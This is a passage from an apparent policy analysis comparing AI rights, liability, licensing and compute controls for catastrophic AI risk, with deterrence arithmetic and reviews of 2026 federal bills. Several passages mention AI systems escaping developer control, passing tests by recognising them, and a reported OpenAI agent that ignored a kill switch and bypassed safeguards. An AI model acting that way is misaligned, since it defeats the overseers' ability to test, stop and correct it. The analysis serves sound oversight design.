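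Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail against a system that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trading with them. If the first systems considered for rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They think only an extremely powerful system would reach this point, because even an AI better than humans at everything might save time by paying humans to do less valuable work. This argument would not hold if the AI and humans needed the same scarce resource, such as energy.

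They also accept that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful system used its earnings to become too powerful to control. The limits on self-improvement are meant to prevent this, but they work only if humans can detect breaches. Humans could also give an AI more to lose by attacking, for example with a shutdown system that worked some of the time or a way to cripple production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

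Salib and Goldstein propose AI rights for a world in which developers build such systems anyway. They say that forbidding these systems until researchers can make them safe "might be wise, if feasible", but see political, practical and international obstacles to a ban.

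## What would licensing have to do?

Nuclear reactors, airliners and new medicines need official approval before anyone may operate or sell them. Licensing forbids an activity until the applicant has met set conditions, so the state can act on a breach without waiting for harm. Shavell's 1984 article gives four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they would escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

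### Shavell's four grounds applied to AI

Liability lets each company choose precautions using its own knowledge of its risks, whereas a single standard for every company will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Frontier developers know their models far better than any official does, which seems to favour liability.

Shavell allows an exception. Some risks come to light only through costly research, which companies tend to neglect, so a public agency may learn more than they do. Research into how AI systems might escape human control fits this description. An agency could also compare incident reports from every developer and use classified knowledge about weapons. In any case, a developer's knowledge protects other people only if the developer has a reason to act on it. The developer with $1 trillion in the worked example knew the risk formula exactly but still stopped spending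 on care at $2.3 billion.

The larger the harm, the less able a developer is to pay for it, and the stronger the case for regulation over liability. The leading developers could pay for a $1 billion incident, but none could pay for a million deaths.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit is another reason to prefer regulation over liability. Shavell has in mind harms that take years to appear, are hard to trace, or are too small for any one victim to sue over, as is often the case with pollution. If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus, investigators might never find out which model it was, and after human extinction no one would be left to sue the developer.

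Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect everyone, careful or not. But there are very few frontier developers to inspect. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier of one proposed federal law at roughly five companies. Suppose it cost $200 million a year to supervise each of them, or $1 billion in total. The developer with $1 trillion left an expected harm of $80 trillion from a single system, so supervision would be worth the money if it reduced that harm by one part in 80,000.

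Shavell allows for using regulation and liability together. A regulator can't observe everything a company does, and liability gives the company a reason to take care in what the regulator can't see. So a licensed developer should still have to pay for accidents when it can afford the damages.

### How likely must detection be?

A licence can work where damages cannot because the state can punish a breach while the developer still has money and the courts still sit. Suppose a developer is thinking of training a system without a licence. It gains G if nobody finds out. If the authorities detect the breach in time, they stop the work, so the developer gains nothing and also loses S. With a chance q of detection in time, it can expect to gain

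(1 − q)G − qS

This is negative, so the breach doesn't pay, when

q > G ÷ (G + S)

This condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe, so the penalty deters just as well whether the system could kill a thousand people or everyone. The developer's means still matter, because S cannot exceed what the developer has to lose. The table shows the lowest chance of detection that deters a breach.

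| What the developer loses if detected | $200 billion prize | $5 trillion prize |
|---|---|---|
| $365 million ($1 million a day for a year) | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| $3.65 billion ($10 million a day for a year) | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| $20 billion | 91% | 99.6% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 83% |

No regulator detects 98 per cent of breaches in time, so a daily fine of the kind Congress has been considering would deter very little on its own. Only a threat to the whole business lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence to one that inspectors might achieve. Even then, a start-up with $20 billion to lose is hard to deter. The larger prize of $5 trillion is speculative, but it is only about three and a half times OpenAI's reported target valuation, and the first company to build a superintelligent system might hope for more.

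Competition makes deterrence harder. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would gain $200 billion from an undetected breach. A 17 per cent chance of losing everything is enough to deter it. Now suppose a rival is about to win the race, and the developer will be worth only $200 billion if it obeys the law. Breaking the law could gain it $1 trillion and would put only $200 billion at risk, so the chance needed to deter it rises to 83 per cent. A regulator that let one developer cheat would therefore make the others much harder to deter.

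Inspectors also have to find an unlicensed training run before it causes harm. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding one in any month, they will find 47 per cent of six-month runs before they finish. That is enough to deter a developer seeking the $200 billion prize. For the $5 trillion prize, inspectors would need about 17 months to have a high enough chance of finding the run.

### What the licence has to cover

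A licence that applied only to release would come too late for some of the worst risks. A developer can profit from a system it never releases, for example by using it to design the next one, and it can lose control of a system in its own data centre. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal test that used a model OpenAI had not released. The breach prompted two congressmen to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed it. The bill might not have covered that breach, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and leaves out incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

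Developers would need a licence to train a model as well as to release it. A finished model is a set of files that someone could steal or leak, and a very capable system might try to escape before its developer had finished testing it. A regulator that first saw the model at release could refuse permission to sell it, but the dangerous system would already exist.

The licence also needs a stated ceiling on risk, because without one nobody can tell whether an applicant qualifies. American aviation rules accept a fault that would destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. The nuclear regulator aims for damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. In the worked example, the right ceiling for AI would be one in 80 million. With extinction valued at $80 quadrillion as before, even a one-in-a-million risk is an expected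 harm of $80 billion. The ceiling would also have to apply to the combined risk of all licensed systems, because 1,000 systems with a risk of one in a million each would together carry a risk of about one in 1,000.

The main federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets no such number. Its test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. An economist would frame the question this way, but it means the acceptable risk rises with the forecast benefits. If a model promised $1 trillion of benefits, a one in 80,000 chance of extinction would be acceptable. If its developer persuaded the assessors that the benefits were $80 trillion, the limit would rise to one in 1,000.

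Whoever issues the licence must also be able to stop the work and take control of the model. If a developer could pay the penalty and keep what it had built, deterrence would require a chance of punishment greater than the prize divided by the amount at stake (q > G ÷ S). With $1 trillion at stake, the required chance would rise only from 17 to 20 per cent for the $200 billion prize. For the $5 trillion prize it would be 500 per cent, so even certain punishment would not deter the breach.

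### Could a developer prove that its system is safe enough?

Developers test models by giving them thousands of tasks and watching for dangerous behaviour. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, that upper limit is three in 10,000, which is 300 times a ceiling of one in a million.

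Three million clean trials would be enough to show that the risk from a single task is below the ceiling, and an automated test could run that many. But the ceiling has to cover everything the system does after release. If it performs a billion tasks and any one of them could lead to catastrophe, the risk per task must be below one in a thousand trillion, and no one could run enough trials to show that.

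More trials would not help if a system behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a developer's tests are misleading in this way and, if they are, a 1 per cent chance that the system will cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then at least one in 10,000, however many tests the system passes. To reduce it to one in a million, the developer would need to be 99.99 per cent sure that its tests were not misleading.

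Safety is easier to argue for weaker systems, because an evaluator who finds that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, even with expert help, doesn't need to know whether it would try to. This argument stops working as models become more capable, and it cannot apply to superintelligence. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model. Even for reactors, as Trout pointed out, the official estimate of how often serious incidents would happen was far too optimistic.

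Tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch", bypassed several safeguards and ran until someone intervened manually. A regulator could reasonably refuse a licence on that evidence. But if the agent had stopped when told to, the regulator would have learned little about whether a more capable version would stop.

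Today's tests could not show that a system able to escape human control carries a risk below one in a million. They might show that the risk is below one in 1,000, but the expected harm at that level is $80 trillion.

While tests are this weak, the outcome of a licence application depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the risk is below one in a million, it will fail, and the licensing requirement will amount to a ban until the science improves. If the government must show that the risk is above that, it will usually fail too, and the developer can go ahead.

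### Four federal proposals

None of the federal proposals in the table is law, and none would make a developer prove that its risk is below a stated ceiling.

| Proposal | Who decides | At what stage | Who must show what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Before release | The developer must take part in testing | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Department, with help from licensed verifiers | Development, internal use and release | Commerce must show an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison |
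| Senate "duty of care" talks | Commerce Department, perhaps with the courts | Unsettled | The developer must show reasonable precautions if asked | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Release or use | Commerce must show a foreseeable and imminent risk | None reported |

#### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Senator Josh Hawley's bill comes closest to requiring permission before release. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their developers would have to give the Energy Department the code, training data and model. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the department would try to make each system misbehave, using methods at least as strong as real attackers use, and would assess whether the system might become superintelligent.

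But the bill would require developers to take part in the tests before release, not to pass them. Real licensing might come later, since the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring computer hardware. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day.

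#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill in July 2026. It forbids a large developer to develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a statement. This requirement falls short of a licence because the statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that ignored the requirement would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

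The bill licenses the organisations that check developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation approved by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have full access to staff and systems, examine internal use as well as public release, and report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

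The Secretary could then order the developer to stop training, using or releasing the model. In an emergency, the order could take effect without warning. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Orders would bind the developer's successors and cover modified versions of the model. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to justify the order with adequate evidence.

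These powers can stop work even at the earliest stages. But they apply only to a present or impending risk, and the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material". A one in a million chance of extinction would probably not qualify, despite its expected harm of $80 billion.

Prison would be the strongest part of the penalty. By the earlier formula, a fine of $10 million a day for a year deters a company from seizing a $200 billion prize only if the chance of detection is above 98 per cent. A hired executive who owns 0.1 per cent of the company and would give up $500 million to avoid ten years in prison is easier to deter. Her share of the prize is $200 million, so a 28 per cent chance of detection would deter her if detection always led to the full sentence. For a founder who owned 10 per cent and would give up the same amount to avoid prison, the chance would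 have to be 96 per cent. The prison term applies only to people who wilfully break an emergency order, so it would not deter anyone from building a dangerous model before the order is issued.

#### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, Senate leaders of both parties were discussing a law that would let the Secretary of Commerce send government auditors to test developers' products and ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The negotiators were also debating whether the government should need a court's help to block a model.

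This proposal would put more of the burden on developers. But reasonable care is also the standard in a negligence case, so a developer that ran the usual tests might pass even if it could not show that the system was safe.

#### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the company's underlying policy framework would limit the rules to developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

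Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

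An independent judge protects developers from a politically motivated or careless official. But for the worst risks, the judge would need evidence that nobody has yet. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards, which suits a danger that could spread within hours.

#### Where the proposals stand

In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early December Trahan was rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte, to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules and to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules, and the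 law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Capture and weak expertise

A regulator may come to serve the companies it supervises. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the American aviation authority had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification. The Commerce Department, which would be in charge under three of the four proposals, has faced similar suspicions over its control of chip exports. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that its agents spent months investigating a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to another department. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure.

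Private auditors have a similar conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and that Bullock warned evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic admitted that the wording of the part that overrides state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

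The FRONTIER Act would address some of this. The government would license verifiers only if they were independent of the AI industry, and could revoke the licence of one that approved unsafe models. But developers would still choose their verifier, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. It would be better for the regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Esther Duflo and other economists tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them centrally, the auditors reported pollution more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

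Even an honest official may not understand a frontier model. Licensing can partly avoid this problem by making the applicant explain why its system is safe. The official then has to find gaps in the explanation, which is easier than writing detailed safety rules for a technology that changes every few months. Licensing also gives the developer a reason to share what it knows, whereas liability gives it a reason to keep quiet. That advantage disappears when the government has to prove the danger, as it would under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft.

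An official who cannot follow the argument can refuse the licence. Some of those refusals will be mistakes that deprive the public of useful products, but officials can reverse them later, which may not be possible after they approve a system that escapes control.

### Entrenchment and delay

Licensing favours large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more revenue. Incumbents may welcome it for that reason. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, and the FRONTIER Act has three tiers, with lighter duties for smaller companies.

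Exempting companies with little revenue is a mistake when developers are judgement-proof, because the companies with the least to lose need supervision most. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up with $20 billion from investors and no revenue could train a frontier model without a licensed verifier, because only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue must hire one. A threshold based on what a system can do, or on the computing power used to build it, would avoid this. The bill uses computing power to define a frontier model, but it allows officials only to raise that threshold, even though better algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power. Subsidising audits would be a safer way to help newcomers than exempting them.

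Licensing also delays useful products. If a new system would bring $1 trillion of benefits a year, a six-month review costs $500 billion. If we value the loss from extinction at $80 quadrillion, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 160,000. A review that only checked whether the developer had filed its documents would not lower that probability.

The government can already act quickly, though without clear rules. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI called this a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed to replace it with legislation. The FRONTIER Act would do so partly by making its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of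 an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

A new system would take time to start. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, some developers might have no verifier until mid-2028 or later. Meanwhile, the bill would stop states from adding or enforcing their own requirements on the same subjects. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

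## What would compute controls have to do?

Fines, damages and prison work by threatening someone with a loss. Compute controls instead keep a developer from getting the processing power it would need to build a dangerous system. A company without enough chips can't train the system, regardless of how much it has to lose.

Compute controls still need sanctions to stop suppliers from selling chips illegally. But a large chipmaker is easier to deter than a developer, because it earns only the profit on the sale and would not own the superintelligent system. Suppose illegal sales would earn it $1 billion, and it would lose $100 billion if caught. Under the detection condition used for licences, a 1 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it, compared with 83 per cent for a developer with $1 trillion to lose and a $5 trillion prize.

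### Why chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute controls. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a government can count and a seller can refuse to supply. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them, usually in a data centre that uses a lot of power.

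According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If governments could not track new chips, they could stop production at a handful of factories.

Laws usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At an average of 40 per cent of that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Senator Hawley's bill.

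### Registries and sales records

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record who owned it from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to working, and thinks a registry would take some engineering but no new research.

For now, researchers have to piece together ownership from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers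 sites with only 15 per cent of the chips.

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they need this for billing. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

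A registry could show that chips had gone missing or that a company was buying far more chips than its declared business needed, but not what anyone was computing.

### Export licences

Export licences are the most developed compute control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but not consistently. The Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in return for a 25 per cent payment to the government, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. Nvidia later stopped these sales.

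In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, extended the rules to companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a company based in China or another restricted country with more computing power than a set limit, equal to about 750 H100s.

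Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need a licence. Recipients based in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report those shipments every month. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, which removes the supplier's reason to avoid asking questions.

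The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law on remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Congress may add to these controls. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to track their chips. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

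Export controls can be strict. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But the controls apply to foreign buyers, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can buy as many chips as they can afford. To restrain an American developer, the government would have to require a licence to buy or run a large cluster in the United States.

### Inspecting data centres

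Inspectors could count the chips at a site, check them against a registry and look for forbidden training runs. Ansari thinks inspections are possible now, since nuclear inspectors already do similar work, although inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspections also need to come at short notice, or an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The committee version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows "periodic on-site audits" as one way to comply, and these could be scheduled visits.

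Software can help work out what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against a developer that disguises its training run.

Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because they need unusually large cooling equipment for their size. In one test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to a hospital's or supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't reliably reveal small sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as that container.

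### Checking where chips are

Servers in known places can check roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

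The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

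On 30 November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5 per cent of the world total, and Nvidia has announced no penalty for customers that refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted.

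The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some form of tracking. Exporters might not have to use location signals, because the bill also allows inspections and statements from the companies. Tracking would detect a chip moved to China, but not a dangerous training run in Texas.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

Other proposals would build the limit into the chip. The H100 already counts the operations it performs, but its makers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A more secure version might put a separate processor in a sealed case. That processor would count operations and destroy its secret keys if anyone opened the case.

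The chip could also need a licence code that expires, which would let a regulator stop a training run remotely by withholding a new code. In one design, a chip without a current code runs at 1 per cent of its normal speed. In another, 10,000 small circuits spread across the chip each stop working when the code expires, so an owner would have to defeat all of them. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

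These controls are not ready, and Ansari notes that nobody has built a working prototype of the counting hardware. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If they started in January 2027, most large clusters might have it by some point between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Governments could also limit how fast chips exchange data with chips outside their own group, so that nobody could combine the groups into a large cluster. Better methods of training over slow connections are making this limit less useful.

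### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, because models trained with more than that might be dangerous. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after five years the cap allows a model that would have taken 243 times as many operations at the start. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the figure is 7,776.

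The speed of this progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over five years, the improvement compounds to about 20-fold at the low end and 4,100-fold at the high end.

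If training efficiency triples every year, the law would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the same models out of reach. After five years, the cap would be about 4 × 10^23 operations, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If efficiency instead improves sixfold every year, the cap would be about 10^22 after five years. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

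Lowering the cap also makes violations harder to find. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to train a model that needs 10^26 operations today, using H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Size of site | How it looks from outside | Today | After five years at 3 times a year | After five years at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Unusually large cooling equipment | 9.5 months | 29 hours | 54 minutes |
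| 1,000 H100s | Cooling like a hospital's | 8 years | 12 days | 9 hours |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a container | 79 years | 4 months | 4 days |

A cap of 10^26 is fairly easy to enforce now, because a site small enough to escape detection by satellite would need most of a year to exceed it. Within five years, a shipping container might hold enough hardware to exceed the cap. Faster chips would shorten these times further.

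The table may be too pessimistic, though. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones, so a rate measured on the largest models may not apply to a cluster of 100 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other controls do. Tracking new chips from the factory depends much less on the size of the cap, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Governments therefore have a reason to start a chip registry early, when most dangerous projects would still need a site large enough to find. If most governments began counting hardware only in the 2030s, they might be too late to enforce the cap on chips already in hidden sites.

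### Getting around a cap

Developers can also make a model more capable after training it by training it further on a narrow task, enlarging it, using its answers to teach another model, or letting it work longer on each problem. If the law counted each training run separately, a developer could perform 9 × 10^25 operations, enlarge the model and perform another 9 × 10^25. A better law would add the runs together.

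A cap on training can't limit the compute a model uses afterwards, so some proposals would also limit a cluster's speed. The strictest limit Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10^19 operations per second, the top speed of about 10,000 H100s. Such a limit would apply whether the cluster was training a model or running one, but it would also restrict ordinary services with millions of users.

A developer could also spread its training over many sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are probably much larger, so this doesn't prove that anyone could train one this way. If it becomes possible, ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could do the work of one site with 10,000, and each would look like a hospital from above. The November export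 rule counts linked data centres together, but officials can only apply it if they discover that the sites are linked.

Existing chips are a further problem, because new hardware limits would not apply to them. If the million or so unaccounted-for chips were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. They probably have many owners, but a government or a rich company might gather enough for a large hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they can't rule it out.

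### Smuggling and foreign chipmaking

Smugglers already move chips in large numbers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At an assumed $30,000 each, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, more than three times the number at the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, also faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China.

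The Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the fines the government collects, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But many smugglers may be judgement-proof. If a small trading company illegally sells $100 million worth of chips and has only $50,000 left when the government fines it, the person who reported it would get at most $15,000. A reward from public money would not depend on how much money the smuggler had left.

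A country that can't buy chips may learn to make its own. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of compute controls, because foreign export rules wouldn't constrain a country with its own supply chain. Governments can slow this process by restricting sales of chipmaking machines, as the Match Act would. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. But China could build one openly, and only an international agreement could then bring its chips under control.

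### The data centre moratorium bill

The bluntest proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have the powerful server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Twenty megawatts is enough to power about 20,000 H100s.

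The construction ban would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented job losses from AI, shared the industry's wealth with the public and protected communities near data centres. One of those laws would have to end the ban explicitly. The Commerce Department would also have to forbid exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The export ban has no end date, so it would continue for those countries even after construction resumed in the United States. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

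The ban would be easy to enforce because a large building site is hard to hide. The bill sets no fine for breaking the ban, but the Energy Department could inspect sites and refuse future permits. A developer that can't get the building is blocked no matter how much it owns or hopes to gain.

But the bill would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in an existing data centre. A developer that already had 100,000 H100s could still perform 10^26 operations every 29 days, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips each year. To prevent this, the bill would also need to limit how developers use the chips they have.

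The bill would also block much more than dangerous training, because a hospital's diagnostic service may need the same kind of building as a superintelligence project. Its conditions for ending the ban include electricity prices and union jobs, so the ban could continue after regulators had solved the safety problem. More than 100 communities had passed their own moratoriums by March 2026, according to Sanders's office, but a developer can avoid a local ban by building elsewhere.

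### Cost, surveillance and concentrated power

Narrower controls are also costly for the companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in three months from sales of less advanced chips to China and nearby markets, and ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. These companies therefore have a strong reason to lobby against new rules. Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting an earlier bill of his, which would have let American customers buy chips before Chinese customers could.

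Monitoring also exposes private information. Inspectors might learn a developer's trade secrets, and records of computing use might reveal what a company or government agency is working on. Some designs would let a developer prove that it had obeyed a limit without showing its model or data. But the secure hardware they rely on currently works on a single chip, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands.

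Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules, which would protect universities, small businesses and individuals. That exemption becomes harder to keep as the cap falls. One of the proposed international agreements already calls for monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If dangerous training eventually fits in a container, governments will have to watch many thousands of small sites or accept that they can't enforce the cap.

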